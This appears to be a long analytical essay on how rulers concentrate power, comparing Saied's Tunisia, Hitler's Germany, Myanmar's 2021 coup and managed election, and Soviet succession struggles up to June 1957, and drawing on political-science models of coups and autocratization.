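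### From a suspended parliament to a new constitution

Tunisia was the only country to come out of the 2011 Arab uprisings as a democracy, but by 2021 many Tunisians associated its parliament with shady deals and pointless quarrels. *Tunísia* (Brésillon, 2026) cites polls in which 86 percent supported suspending parliament. President Saied's approval rating rose from 30 to 82 percent.

Saied acted during a deadly wave of Covid-19, after a day of protests against the government. Article 80 of the constitution let the president take exceptional measures against an imminent danger. He used it to dismiss the prime minister, suspend parliament for 30 days and lift its members' immunity, although the article required parliament to stay in session. After 30 days, the speaker or 30 deputies could ask the Constitutional Court whether the danger still existed, but Tunisia had no such court. Parliament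 had to elect four of its judges, each with 145 of the 217 votes, and in seven years the parties had agreed on only one. In April 2021 Saied had refused to sign a law that would have made the appointments easier.

The army could still have refused to help, but soldiers closed off the parliament building and turned away the speaker, Rached Ghannouchi, the leader of the Islamist party Ennahda. As president, Saied was the army's lawful commander, and that April he had claimed command of the police as well. The dismissed prime minister did not resist. Several of Ennahda's opponents were glad to see parliament closed. Some trade union leaders also welcomed the takeover, according to *Tunisia rocked by protests*, a partisan account from the Revolutionary Communist International.

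In August Saied extended parliament's suspension indefinitely, and on 22 September he gave himself the power to rule by decree, with no parliament sitting to object. The September decree also abolished the temporary panel that had been reviewing laws in place of the missing court. The UGTT, the national trade union confederation, criticised the decree but did not call a strike against it.

The Supreme Judicial Council appointed and disciplined judges, which gave them some protection from the president. In February 2022 police locked its building, and Saied replaced it with a provisional council. Judges protested, but most of the public had little sympathy for them. On 30 March more than half of the deputies met online and voted to cancel Saied's exceptional measures, but no police unit would enforce their vote. He dissolved parliament that evening, although Article 80 forbade it.

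By then Saied had announced a referendum for July, and in April he issued a decree changing how members of the electoral commission that would run it were chosen. Parliament used to elect them. Under the decree, Saied chose three of the seven himself, and the new judicial council proposed candidates for three more. One member told the Tunisian news site Nawaat (2022) that the commission had not met to agree on a response and that he personally had "no problem" with the change. Nawaat notes that the constitution called for five independent authorities and that only the electoral commission was in place.

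On 1 June Saied gave himself the power to dismiss judges and dismissed 57 of them, accusing them of corruption and of protecting terrorism suspects. Judges went on strike for about four weeks. In August the Administrative Court suspended most of the dismissals, but the government did not reinstate the judges.

The new constitution, which greatly strengthened the presidency, passed on 25 July 2022 with 94.6 percent of the vote on a turnout of 30.5 percent. Arab News' *Tunisian president slams Venice Commission over report on constitutional referendum* reported that Saied had kept political parties out of the drafting. Most large parties boycotted the vote, but in separate camps, because secular parties that blamed Ennahda for the previous decade would not campaign with it. The referendum had no minimum turnout, so the boycott could not block the constitution.

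### Trials and re-election

Mass arrests of opposition politicians began in February 2023, after Saied had gained control of judges' careers. He called the detainees "traitors and terrorists" and said that judges who acquitted them would be their accomplices, according to Reuters' *Tunisian Cassation Court upholds long sentences for opposition members*. The authorities charged forty people with conspiring to overthrow him.

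In 2024, the electoral commission helped Saied by refusing the Administrative Court's order to readmit three presidential candidates. Then, days before the vote, a new parliament elected on a turnout of about 11 percent took away the court's power to rule on election disputes. Saied won with about 90 percent of the vote.

On 3 September 2026 Tunisia's highest court upheld sentences of up to 45 years in the conspiracy case, in a ruling that covered 34 people (allAfrica, *Tunisia Court Upholds Long Sentences in Mass Trial of Opposition Figures*, 2026). Six weeks later the UGTT led thousands of people through Tunis in the largest protest against Saied in years (Amara, *Tunisians stage biggest protest in years against President Saied*, 2026). Parties from across the political spectrum joined it, which Mediafax's *Valul de proteste se extinde pe glob* (2026) describes as a rare show of unity.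 Several hundred people rallied in Sfax on 29 November, and the organisers planned more protests before 17 December, the anniversary of the start of the 2011 uprising (Africanews, *Hundreds of Tunisians rally in Sfax over cost of living, shrinking freedoms*, 2026).

### Correction or coup

Saied says that his actions are legal and aim to end years of chaos and corruption (Africanews, *Tunisian president extends state of emergency for another 11 months*, 2026). His supporters called July 2021 a correction of the revolution's course. He also said that choosing a prime minister without parliament would promote women's equality, since he appointed a woman, and that he postponed local elections because he preferred direct democracy. *The would-be autocrats' toolkit* (van Lit and van Ham, 2025) uses both as examples of how democratic justifications make it harder to recognise an attack on democracy.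 In November 2026 he was still describing his presidency as a "war of national liberation" and blaming water and power cuts on deliberate disruption (allAfrica, *Tunisie*, 2026).

Two outside bodies rejected the legal argument but could not make Saied comply. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled in September 2022 that the decrees had "disproportionately disrupted" the work of elected institutions, and ordered Tunisia to repeal them (Africa Confidential's *African Union offers hope for oppositionists seeking diplomatic support*). The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, had warned in its *Urgent Opinion on the Constitutional and Legislative Framework* (2022) that a credible referendum in July 2022 was not realistic. Saied replied, "Our country is not a farm or an orchard" (The Maghreb Times), and threatened to leave the commission.

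The claim that the public supported Saied is stronger for July 2021 than for anything he did later. The polls measured support for closing an unpopular parliament, when he was promising to close it for 30 days. Nobody had yet asked Tunisians about dismissing judges or rewriting the constitution, and when he held a referendum on the new constitution, seven in ten registered voters did not vote.

### Germany in 1933 and 1934

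Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 with a mass party and a large militia, the SA, behind him. But his cabinet included only two other Nazis, and President Paul von Hindenburg commanded the army and could dismiss him. Saied, by contrast, began with no party but already held the presidency.

| Institution | Tunisia (from 25 July 2021) | Germany (from 30 January 1933) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers over citizens | Already in force since 2015 | 28 February 1933 |
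| Power to make laws | 22 September 2021 | 23 March 1933 |
| Courts | February to June 2022 | Purge of officials, including judges, from April 1933 |
| Rival parties | Arrests of many leaders from February 2023 | All banned or dissolved by July 1933 |
| Army | Obeyed him from the first night | Personal oath on 2 August 1934 |

The German emergency decree followed a fire in the parliament building, the Reichstag. It suspended freedom of speech and assembly and let the police hold people without trial. Saied inherited similar powers under Tunisia's state of emergency, which began after a bomb attack on the presidential guard in November 2015 and which presidents have renewed ever since.

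The Enabling Act let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. It needed a two-thirds majority, which the Nazis and their allies did not have. Police had arrested the communist deputies or driven them into hiding. The Catholic Centre Party then supplied the missing votes, after Hitler promised its leaders to respect the churches and the courts. They asked him to put these promises in a letter. He agreed, but they never received it.

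Hitler could not treat the army this way while Hindenburg was alive. Its generals saw the SA as a rival, and in June 1934 Hitler had the SA's leaders killed. When Hindenburg died on 2 August, Hitler took over the presidency, and the defence minister had every soldier swear an oath to Hitler by name. Saied had the army's obedience from the start while Hitler secured it last, mainly because Saied began as president and Hitler as chancellor.

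### Whether there is a usual order

Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, looked for a common sequence in 69 periods of democratic decline between 1900 and 2021. They used 31 indicators of three kinds of check on a government. Horizontal checks come from other parts of the state, such as courts and parliament. Diagonal checks come from the media and civil society, and vertical checks come from elections and parties.

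Their method compares the indicators in pairs, each on a scale from 0 to 4. If one indicator has the higher value in more than half of the recorded stages, they infer that it declined later. An indicator's score is the number of others inferred to have declined later minus the number inferred to have declined earlier, so a high score means an early decline. On average, horizontal checks fell first, diagonal checks second and vertical checks last. A revised version, *How Autocratization Unfolds* (2025), finds the same order in 63 periods up to 2022.

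Tunisia fits the pattern fairly well. Saied moved against parliament and the judicial council before he changed the electoral commission. But his harshest restriction on speech, a decree against false news, came only in September 2022, after the new constitution. Sato and colleagues find that since 1994 the media and civil society have tended to lose ground later than they did before then.

However, the method cannot easily distinguish an institution that a ruler attacked first from one that was weak all along. In an invented example, courts score 2, 2 and 1 in three successive stages, and elections score 4, 3 and 2. Elections deteriorated first, but the method places their decline later because they score higher than the courts at every stage. This result depends on the paper's explicit assumption that a 2 for courts is equivalent to a 2 for elections. The method also does not account for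 how long each stage lasted, which removes much of the difference between Germany's two months and Tunisia's year.

Van Lit and van Ham cite two studies with a different order, in which decline most often starts with civil society and the media. They suggest that rulers choose methods according to what is likely to work in their country. In their own study, they identify over 400 separate actions by elected leaders who undermined democracy between 1990 and 2023, but they leave the question of sequence to future research.

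Perhaps rulers take over whichever institution is weakest at the time. This explanation risks being circular, since any institution that falls looks weak afterwards, but Tunisia offers some independent evidence. The polls show how few people would defend parliament, and the Constitutional Court's empty seats were on record before July 2021. The UGTT was stronger than either, with members in most public services, and Saied left it alone for longer. In Germany, chancellors had governed since 1930 largely through emergency decrees that Hindenburg signed, so the Reichstag had lost much of its power before Hitler took office.

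An institution's weakness does not fully explain when it is taken over. Hitler's followers occupied the offices of Germany's large trade unions in May 1933, more than a year before the army's oath. Saied seems to have chosen some targets because he needed them soon. He took over the electoral commission three months before a referendum and dismissed the judges before the big trials. The office a ruler starts from, the resistance he expects and his next deadline probably predict the order of takeovers better than any fixed sequence does.

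### Planned, improvised and obeyed

Saied had known for years what political system he wanted. In 2019 he campaigned for one built up from local councils, with little role for parties, and the 2022 constitution added a second chamber for the regions. He also had written advice in the form of a memo to his chief of staff, leaked in May 2021, that proposed using Article 80 to take full powers. Saied confirmed that his office had received it but said he could not be held responsible for what others wrote to him.

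The details look much less planned. The 30-day suspension became indefinite, and the country had no prime minister for two months. Saied dissolved parliament within hours of a vote he had been unable to prevent. The law professor he chose to lead the drafting of the constitution disowned the published text, and Saied then issued 46 corrections to it less than three weeks before the referendum.

A flawless adviser could have spared Saied these embarrassments, but he succeeded without one. Forethought's researchers worry that AI would find legal loopholes for a leader. This case partly supports them, because the lack of a constitutional court was a loophole that mattered. But Saied was a lawyer and could find it himself, and it would have helped him little if the soldiers had let the deputies into parliament.

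Saied had no ruling party to reward and no armed partner to reassure, so he needed few people to believe in a long-term bargain. He needed soldiers and police to follow orders, officials to keep working, and opponents to stay divided. If an outside power could have enforced his promises, parliament would have reopened in August 2021. People who believed the suspension was temporary had less reason to resist it, just as the Centre Party's trust had helped Hitler. Neither strategy nor trust limited Saied enough to prevent him from taking control.

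Trust may matter more for how long Saied keeps power. In October 2026 a military court sentenced a party leader, Olfa Hamdi, to four years in prison, partly for inciting soldiers to disobey orders (Reuters' *Tunisia military court sentences opposition figure Olfa Hamdi to four years*). With so many opponents in prison, he would have little reason to believe a promise of a safe retirement. His allies also have no party that would outlast him and protect them. Brésillon writes that a few days of doubt about his health in July 2026 were enough to make a coup seem imminent. Under the 2022 constitution, the head of the Constitutional Court takes over if the president dies, but deputies were still asking for that court to be set up in November 2026, according to Babnet's *أبرز الأحداث السياسية في تونس خلال أسبوع* (2026).

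## Myanmar since 2021: justifying a coup and holding a managed election

Saied held his referendum a year after suspending Tunisia's parliament. Myanmar's army took power on 1 February 2021 and waited almost five years to hold an election, by which time it was fighting a civil war. The coup's leader, General Min Aung Hlaing, had promised at the start to hold a free election and hand power to the winner. The army's party won the election, and parliament made him president in April 2026.

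### From a fraud claim to a presidency

Aung San Suu Kyi's National League for Democracy (NLD) won the November 2020 election by a landslide. The army alleged fraud and cited 8.6 million irregularities in the voter lists, but the election commission rejected the claim on 28 January 2021. Four days later, on the morning the new parliament was due to meet, soldiers arrested Suu Kyi and other leading politicians. Fearon and Francois write in *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar* (2026) that the army never produced any evidence of fraud.

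The military produced legal documents to justify the coup. The day after seizing power, it appointed a new election commission under Thein Soe, a former general. He had run the 2010 election, which the army's Union Solidarity and Development Party (USDP) won. In July 2021 the new commission annulled the 2020 results. Mizzima (2026), a Myanmar news organisation, points out that the commission had no power to do this. Under the election law, only a rival candidate or a voter could challenge a result, one constituency at a time, before a tribunal.

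The constitution, which the army wrote, normally allows a state of emergency to be extended twice, for six months each time, but the army extended it seven times. Min Aung Hlaing said in 2021 that he would hold an election by August 2023 "without fail", but emergency rule lasted until July 2025.

Meanwhile the junta changed who could compete. A January 2023 law required national parties to recruit 100,000 members within 90 days, a hundred times the previous requirement, and to open offices in half of the country's 330 townships. The NLD, which had won about four-fifths of the elected seats in 2020, refused to register. The election commission dissolved it in March 2023, along with 39 other parties. A July 2025 law set prison terms of three to seven years for speech that harmed the election. According to UNOG's *Myanmar military controlled ballot exacerbates violence and social division* (2026),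 a briefing by the UN human rights office, the army arrested 404 people under this law, and one person received 49 years for posting anti-election material.

The election took place in three rounds, on 28 December 2025 and on 11 and 25 January 2026. The USDP won 339 of the 420 elected seats. The army appoints another 166 members, so the army and its party hold 505 of the 586 seats, or 86 percent.

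### What the turnout figures measure

| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Voters, out of those eligible where polling took place | 13.1 of 24.2 million | 54% |
| Voters, out of everyone of voting age | 13.1 of 35 million | 38% |
| USDP's share of the proportional vote for the upper house | 5.7 of 12.6 million | 45% |
| The same USDP votes, out of everyone of voting age | 5.7 of 35 million | 16% |

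The official turnout in the first row compares with about 70 percent in 2015 and 72 percent in 2020. The figure excludes 67 townships where no voting took place and some 4,000 wards and village tracts in other townships. In FIDH's *From Sham to Scam* (2026), the campaign group ALTSEAN-Burma estimates that these exclusions left out 10.5 million voters and that polling covered only 40 percent of the country's territory.

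ALTSEAN-Burma also says that another 11 million people boycotted the vote, which is probably too high. If turnout had matched 2015, about 7 million eligible people in those areas would still not have voted. The other 4 million or so may have stayed away because of a boycott, fear or the war.

The official count is doubtful too. Mizzima checked the first round against accounts from local residents and put turnout at no more than 40 percent, compared with the official 52 percent. In the township of Tedim, it found 3,980 registered voters and 4,235 valid votes. Mizzima is openly hostile to the army, but it is hard to find an innocent explanation for more valid votes than registered voters. Even genuine ballots are a poor measure of support when people cast them out of fear. The UN human rights office reports that over 100 villagers in Sagaing region were arbitrarily detained, made to cast advance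 ballots and released the next day.

The third row of the table may be the most awkward for the army. Its party won less than half the vote even though the party's main rival had been dissolved, but some of the rest went to other parties that had supported the coup.

### Four audiences

Officers want to know whether their leader will last and whether he will share the rewards. The election created seats and ministries for generals who were leaving the army, but it also created a risk for Min Aung Hlaing. The constitution does not let one man be both president and commander-in-chief, so, like al-Bakr and Sisi, he now has to worry about the man who commands the troops. He seems to have prepared for this. Morning Star's *Myanmar's military-backed party declared election winners* (2026) reported that he had signed a law setting up a consultative body through which he could keep influence without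 formally leading the government. DVB's *Min Aung Hlaing appoints Yar Pyae as new Defence Minister* (2026) reported that he appointed Yar Pyae in October 2026.

An election shows superiors which officials obey. Local administrators collected advance ballots, sometimes using threats. These ballots made up 17 percent of the USDP's valid votes in the first round and overturned a rival's lead in several townships. An official who helped do this has more to fear from a change of government, and so more reason to keep serving the present one.

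Foreign governments may need an excuse to deal with a ruler they have shunned. China backed the election, and its envoy said the vote followed from an agreement between Xi Jinping and Min Aung Hlaing. Kugiel calls the vote a "true victory for Russia and China" (*Pseudo-parliamentary Elections in Myanmar*, 2026). The UN's independent expert on human rights in Myanmar called the election a facade (UN News, *Myanmar vote a ‘facade’ to entrench military rule, independent rights expert says*, 2026).

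The neighbours were divided. ASEAN, the Southeast Asian association, did not endorse the election and kept Min Aung Hlaing out of its November 2026 summit in Manila. Its leaders offered to restore Myanmar's full representation gradually if he made progress on their 2021 peace plan, which calls for an end to the violence and talks among all parties. He told parliament he was reconsidering relations with ASEAN. But nearly half of its 11 members have increased direct contacts with him since the election, according to *Myanmar's army-backed leader says he is reconsidering ASEAN ties* (2026). A week after his speech, DVB's *Myanmar regime leader to attend regional summits in Vietnam after ASEAN exclusion* (2026) reported that he would travel to Vietnam. The election therefore helped him much more with governments that already wanted to deal with him than with ASEAN as a group.

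The public was the least receptive audience. The National Unity Government, a rival administration formed by lawmakers elected in 2020, declared in 2023 that anyone who cooperated with the election would be an accomplice to high treason. Some voters told the UN that armed groups had threatened them for voting. The war has killed more than 100,000 people, and fighting continued during the election. The UN human rights office says air attacks killed 170 civilians during the voting period.

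### Strength, weakness or neither

Observers learn less from an election result the more likely an unpopular ruler would have been to announce the same one. Suppose an observer thinks a ruler is equally likely to be strong or weak. Suppose also that a strong ruler would report turnout above half 95 percent of the time, and a weak one who controls the count would do so 90 percent of the time. A report of such turnout would raise the observer's belief that the ruler is strong from 50 percent to only about 51 percent.

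Suppose a strong ruler has a 10 percent chance of having to cancel voting in a fifth of the townships, and a weak ruler an 80 percent chance. Learning of the cancellations then lowers the observer's estimate of the chance that the ruler is strong to 11 percent. Min Aung Hlaing could choose what turnout to announce, but he could not send polling staff to places his soldiers did not hold. The list of townships where voting was cancelled was therefore better evidence of how strong he was than the turnout.

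A vote that exposes weakness can be dangerous for a ruler. Wig and Rød (2016), in *Cues to Coup Plotters*, argue that poor results and opposition protests lead a ruler's colleagues to think a revolution might succeed. The colleagues may then remove him themselves, either as a concession to the opposition or to repress it more effectively. Their statistical study of many countries supports this. Coups often follow elections, and the 2019 article *From Ballot-Boxes to Barracks* suggests that this is because plotters use the results to judge whether they could remove the incumbent without causing popular unrest.

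*Autocratic Elections*, an article in *World Politics*, argues that Mexico's 1982 election helped its ruling party recruit some opponents and repress others over the long term. But in Guatemala that year, allegations of election fraud led to protests and violence, and officers overthrew the dictator, Romeo Lucas García, in March. Mexico's ruling party had held elections for decades. A ruler like Min Aung Hlaing, holding his first, faces the immediate risk before he can know whether he will gain any lasting benefit. He has survived it so far, perhaps because everyone expected the result and his officers learned little about him from it.

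### When coup leaders hold elections

Grewal and Kureshi (2018), in *How to sell a coup*, point out that coup leaders have to justify both why they should rule and how they came to power. Using data on military regimes that began with coups between 1946 and 2014, they test which leaders try to do this by holding elections. They argue that those who overthrew a democratically elected leader are less likely to hold elections, unless they have ties to US military aid. Their case studies are Nigeria's coup of 1983 and Egypt's of 2013.

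A leader who has overthrown an elected government has reasons to avoid a new election, even though he would seem to need one most. He has usually justified the coup by saying that elections produced a bad government. People may compare a new election with the last one, and the party he overthrew may win again. Aid from a government that wants to see elections can outweigh these dangers, as it may have done in Egypt.

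Myanmar's army overthrew an elected government and later held an election without American aid. Fearon and Francois attribute the vote to a desperate search for legitimacy and to pressure from China, so an outside patron may matter even when it is not a democracy. The army had also claimed that the 2020 vote was fraudulent, not that voting was a mistake, which made a new election easier to justify. One country cannot settle either point, and the long delay before the election fits Grewal and Kureshi's argument fairly well.

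Some coup leaders may mean their promises of democracy when they make them. *The Broken Promise*, a chapter on coups that begin this way and end in dictatorship, argues that victory can encourage self-indulgent fantasies, and that officers may also decide a loyal dictator will serve them better than elections. On the first day, listeners cannot tell whether the leader will still mean the promise later, and he may not know himself.

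### France in 1851 and Gabon in 2025

Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte provided an early model for rulers who seek public approval after seizing power. Voters had elected him president of France in December 1848 with about three-quarters of the vote, but the constitution barred him from a second consecutive term. On 2 December 1851 he dissolved the assembly and restored the vote to millions of men who had lost it the year before. Less than three weeks later, he held a plebiscite, a direct vote on a question that the ruler chooses. About 7.4 million men voted to approve his seizure of power and about 640,000 voted against it.

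By the time of the plebiscite, troops had crushed resistance in Paris and the provinces, and the authorities arrested more than 26,000 people. A "no" vote offered no alternative government. The plebiscite is therefore weak evidence of Louis-Napoleon's popularity, but his victory in 1848, before he controlled the state, is much stronger. In May 1870 he won another plebiscite with over 80 percent of the vote. Four months later the Prussian army captured him and his government fell, so his popularity at home was little help in predicting how long he would last.

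Gabon's General Brice Oligui Nguema also seems to have had real support. In August 2023 he overthrew President Ali Bongo, whose family had ruled since 1967, just after the authorities declared Bongo the winner of a disputed election. Crowds celebrated in the capital. In November 2024 about 92 percent of voters approved a new constitution, on a turnout of about 54 percent. The presidential election was held in April 2025, several months earlier than planned, and Oligui won with about 95 percent of the vote on a turnout of about 70 percent.

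The crowds and the higher turnout are better evidence of Oligui's popularity than his 95 percent of the vote. The new constitution's age limit barred Albert Ondo Ossa, Bongo's main challenger in 2023, and Oligui's best-known remaining opponent had been Bongo's last prime minister. The vote could show that many Gabonese preferred Oligui to the old government, but not how he would do against a strong opponent or whether he would leave office if he lost, as Augusto Pinochet did in Chile after losing the 1988 plebiscite.

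### A promise the army had already broken

Myanmar's generals have lost three national elections. They refused to hand over power after the NLD won in 1990, accepted its victory in 2015, and annulled its victory in 2020. Fearon and Francois explain why the generals briefly accepted defeat by asking how the generals could trust the civilians, rather than how the civilians could trust the generals, which is the usual question.

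Suppose military rule is worth 60 a year to the generals. Opening up the country would bring in aid and investment and raise the total available to 100. But once the generals had left office, a coup would be worth only 30 to them, so an elected government could cut their share to 30 without provoking one. The generals would expect this and stay in power. A constitution that promises them more does not help if the new government can ignore it or find a way around it. In 2016, the NLD got around the constitution's bar on Suu Kyi becoming president by creating the post of state counsellor for her.

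The generals gain by leaving if they keep mines and companies that bring them 65 a year and that a government could take only by fighting. The civilians still get 35. In practice the army kept the ministry that ran local administration, the profits of the jade trade and two large conglomerates. This worked for several years. The arrangement weakens if the army becomes less able to stage a coup, because the government can then demand more. Fearon and Francois argue that a clear sign of such a decline can lead the army to stage a coup while it still can. The 2020 election landslide may have been such a sign, although the army's secrecy makes its reasons hard to establish.

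Better advice might have prevented the coup. The army already had its own sources of income and a veto over constitutional change, and a good forecast of the resistance might have persuaded the generals that they had more to lose than to gain. In this respect, they were limited by strategy. Advice about how to justify the coup afterwards would have helped much less. The army needed to assure its officers that it would stay in charge and the public that it would give up power. An AI system could write a different justification for each audience, but each would also hear what the other was told.

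An enforceable promise would have helped far more. If an outside power could have guaranteed that the army would accept defeat and that the winners would leave the generals their freedom and some of their income, both sides might have preferred a free election to war. Without a guarantee, each new promise is only as credible as the army's record. In November 2026 Min Aung Hlaing announced a peace conference, which a state newspaper said would take place in February 2028. Some of the armed groups he hopes to attract had been fighting the army for decades before the coup, and others took up arms after he overturned an election.

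## The Soviet Union, 1922 to 1957: winning a succession struggle

Soviet leaders had to watch a committee of colleagues, any of whom might want the top job, while Min Aung Hlaing has to watch one general. The Bolsheviks seized power in Russia in 1917 without any rule for replacing their leader, Vladimir Lenin, who had his first stroke in May 1922. They still had none when his successor, Joseph Stalin, died in March 1953. Both times the leading figures promised to rule collectively, but Stalin had beaten the others by the end of 1929, and Nikita Khrushchev had done the same by the summer of 1957.

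On paper, a congress of party delegates elected the Central Committee, which had more than a hundred full members by the 1950s. The Central Committee elected the Politburo, a group of about ten that made most decisions and was called the Presidium from 1952 to 1966.

### Stalin and his allies

Stalin became the party's general secretary in April 1922. His office assigned and transferred officials across the country. Those officials strongly influenced who went to the party congress. The congress elected the Central Committee, which could keep Stalin in his post.

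In notes he dictated that winter, Lenin warned that Stalin had gathered enormous power and suggested moving him to another job. Leading party members heard the notes in May 1924, four months after Lenin's death. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev argued for keeping Stalin anyway. They were more afraid of Leon Trotsky, who had led the Red Army in the civil war, and Stalin was their ally against him.

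Trotsky lost the war ministry in January 1925. Zinoviev and Kamenev then wanted to punish him further, but Stalin refused, which made Stalin look moderate. Stalin soon sided with Nikolai Bukharin, who favoured a milder policy towards the peasants. At the congress that December, Kamenev told the delegates that Stalin could not hold the leadership together. Kamenev's side lost by 559 votes to 65.

In 1926 Zinoviev and Kamenev joined forces with Trotsky. The three had spent years denouncing one another in print, and Stalin's supporters quoted these attacks against them. The party expelled Trotsky and Zinoviev in November 1927, and within months Stalin turned on Bukharin by seizing grain from the peasants. Bukharin secretly visited Kamenev in July 1928 and called Stalin an unprincipled intriguer who changed his theories depending on which rival he wanted to remove. Kamenev's notes later leaked,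 and Stalin used the visit as proof of plotting. Bukharin lost his Politburo seat in November 1929.

Stalin's control of appointments does not explain all of this, since an official who owed him a job could still vote against him. But many local secretaries had their own reasons to support him. Trotsky was calling for more democracy inside the party, which threatened people Moscow had appointed.

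### How small grabs for power add up

*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik 2009) presents a formal model of a rise much like Stalin's. In the model, a dictator can use his position to take power from his ruling coalition, whose members can deter him only by threatening a coup. They can't always tell when he is taking power. If he dismisses a police chief, for example, he may be making a grab for power or just removing a bad police chief. A coup is risky, so they will not attempt one on weak evidence. But each grab they let pass leaves him stronger and makes a later coup less likely to succeed.

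Svolik calls a dictatorship contested as long as the dictator's allies can credibly threaten him. It becomes established if he grows so strong that they no longer can, and he then has little to fear from them. Stalin reached this second stage, as Saddam Hussein later did in Iraq.

An invented example shows how allies can miss their chance. Suppose their posts are worth 50 to them if the ruler respects their share of power, and 20 if he is quietly taking it away. A successful coup secures the 50, and a failed one leaves them with nothing. If they think he is cheating with probability g, staying loyal is worth 50 − 30g. A coup that succeeds with probability s is worth 50s. They do better to strike if

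50s > 50 − 30g, which means g > 5(1 − s) / 3.

At first, a coup has a 70 percent chance of success, and each power grab they let pass lowers that chance by 10 percentage points. They initially believe there is a 30 percent chance that he is cheating. Each suspicious event is twice as likely if he is cheating than if he isn't.

| Suspicious events so far | Chance that a coup succeeds | Certainty the allies need | Certainty they have |
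|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 46% |
| 2 | 60% | 67% | 63% |
| 3 | 50% | 83% | 77% |
| 4 | 40% | 100% | 87% |

The allies grow more suspicious with every event, but never enough to attempt a coup. By the fourth event, even proof that the ruler was cheating would not help them, because a coup is then worth 20, the same as giving in. If each event had been clearer evidence, for example three times as likely if the ruler was cheating as if he was not, the allies' suspicion would have reached 56 percent after the first one and they would have attempted a coup. A ruler who expected that might never have started cheating, so institutions that make his actions visible can protect his allies.

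These allies look only one step ahead. After the first event, waiting is worth about 36 and a coup 35, so a little more foresight would have led them to choose the coup. They also act as one person. Real allies would first have to find others willing to join, and a man who suggests a coup to the wrong colleague may be removed before he can try again.

The model predicts that most coups should come early in a ruler's tenure, before his power has built up. Many dictators should therefore rule briefly and a few for a very long time, with power becoming more concentrated the longer they rule. Svolik (2012) tests such ideas with data on dictatorships from 1946 to 2008. He finds that the risk of a coup falls with time in office. He also finds that insiders removed a large share of the rulers who fell, which supports his choice to treat allies as the main threat.

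That decline could appear even if no ruler gained power. Suppose that half of all new rulers face a 30 percent chance of a coup every year, the other half face a 5 percent chance, and these chances never change. The average is 17.5 percent in the first year, but after five years most of the rulers at higher risk have gone, and the average among the survivors is under 10 percent. Sudduth's estimates also limit the prediction to rulers who, like Stalin and Khrushchev, did not take power in a coup.

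### Two accounts of who wins

Svolik's model explains how a ruler escapes his colleagues' control better than it explains which colleague becomes the ruler. Many political scientists would expect the winner to be the man who offers supporters the best jobs or the most popular policies. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, for example, treat the voting members of the Communist Party as the group that chose Soviet leaders. The historian Robert Daniels described a "circular flow of power", in which leaders promote allies who then support them. Such accounts usually assume that everyone knows which body decides, and that soldiers and police will carry out its decision.

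In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, Torigian (2022) uses party archives and memoirs from the Soviet Union and China to challenge all of this. He argues that personal prestige and compromising material mattered more than patronage or policy. The rules were vague, so rivals fought over which body would decide, and soldiers and police had some freedom to choose whose orders to obey. The rules still had some force. Winners tried to look lawful, and losers almost never left the party to fight it from outside.

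Torigian quotes the political scientist Victor Shih as preferring systematic data on elite networks to a close reading of memoirs. But in a review of *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, Shih calls the book a major contribution.

### The arrest of Beria

On 5 March 1953, while Stalin was still alive, his deputies divided up the top posts. Georgy Malenkov became premier, and Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's best-known colleague, took the foreign ministry. Lavrenty Beria ran the interior ministry, which controlled the political police. Khrushchev was to concentrate on party work, and few people thought he could beat the others.

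Beria tried hard to make friends. According to Torigian, he freed Molotov's wife from prison, cleared the name of another colleague's dead brother, and complained when Khrushchev went a day without telephoning. He also banned torture and proposed letting citizens live where they liked. His colleagues agreed with most of his policies. In later accounts, he fell because of a radical plan for East Germany, but according to the documents, his position was close to Molotov's.

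They feared his ministry far more, because its archives held records of what they had done under Stalin and Beria was using it to investigate party leaders in the republics. In May he reported that the authorities had arrested, killed or exiled 270,000 people in Lithuania, a tenth of its population. A similar report criticised Ukraine, which Khrushchev used to run. Malenkov and Khrushchev would not talk in Malenkov's home for fear of hidden microphones, though they later learned there had been none.

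Khrushchev approached the others one at a time. Kliment Voroshilov, a veteran of the revolution, began by praising Beria, so Khrushchev did not tell him the plan. On 26 June armed officers waited outside a Presidium meeting in the Kremlin. By Khrushchev's account, Malenkov panicked and pressed a hidden button to call in the officers before anyone had voted. Malenkov's draft speech proposed only to demote Beria to running the oil industry, so some members may have expected nothing worse.

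The army moved two tank divisions into Moscow and held Beria in a bunker where his own men could not reach him. Marshal Georgy Zhukov had arranged for the general commanding the Moscow district, a Beria supporter, to be away on an exercise. The Central Committee condemned Beria in his absence, although party rules entitled him to attend when it discussed his case. A special court led by another marshal sentenced him to death that December.

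Torigian finds no reliable evidence that Beria was planning a coup. Unlike the allies in the worked example, Beria's colleagues acted on suspicion. They had reason to hurry, because he had his own troops and files on all of them and could quickly have become too powerful to remove.

### Malenkov, Molotov and the regional secretaries

Malenkov was a good listener who let others speak at meetings. In August 1953 he promised more consumer goods and lower taxes on farms, and peasants began calling an overfull glass of moonshine a "malenkovskii". His colleagues accused him of courting "cheap popularity", brought up his long friendship with Beria, and removed him as premier in 1955.

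Molotov helped Khrushchev to do it, and later said, "Khrushchev tricked me." Khrushchev turned on him the same summer, as Stalin had once turned on his ally Kamenev, and Molotov lost the foreign ministry in 1956.

In September 1953, Khrushchev became first secretary, Stalin's old post under a new name. Between Stalin's death and February 1956, he replaced 45 of the 84 regional and republican party leaders who answered directly to the Central Committee. He also gave regional committees more say over money and jobs. By early 1957 he was pushing through a plan to move control of industry from Moscow's ministries to regional councils.

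### June 1957

On 19 May 1957, Khrushchev told a gathering of intellectuals, many of them outside the party, that he and Molotov did not always agree. Other leaders took this as the start of a public attack on Molotov and wondered who would be next. In June, seven of the Presidium's eleven full members tried to remove Khrushchev as first secretary. The seven included Molotov, Malenkov, Lazar Kaganovich and the new premier, Nikolai Bulganin. They hurried because the leadership was about to visit Leningrad, where they feared Khrushchev would give another speech like the one in May.

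Zhukov, the country's most famous commander from the Second World War, was now defence minister. He refused to accept the majority's decision, demanded a meeting of the Central Committee, and used military planes to bring its members to Moscow. Khrushchev also had a firm hold on the KGB, the successor to Beria's police. When Central Committee members interrupted the Presidium to ask for a hearing, Voroshilov dismissed one of them as a child.

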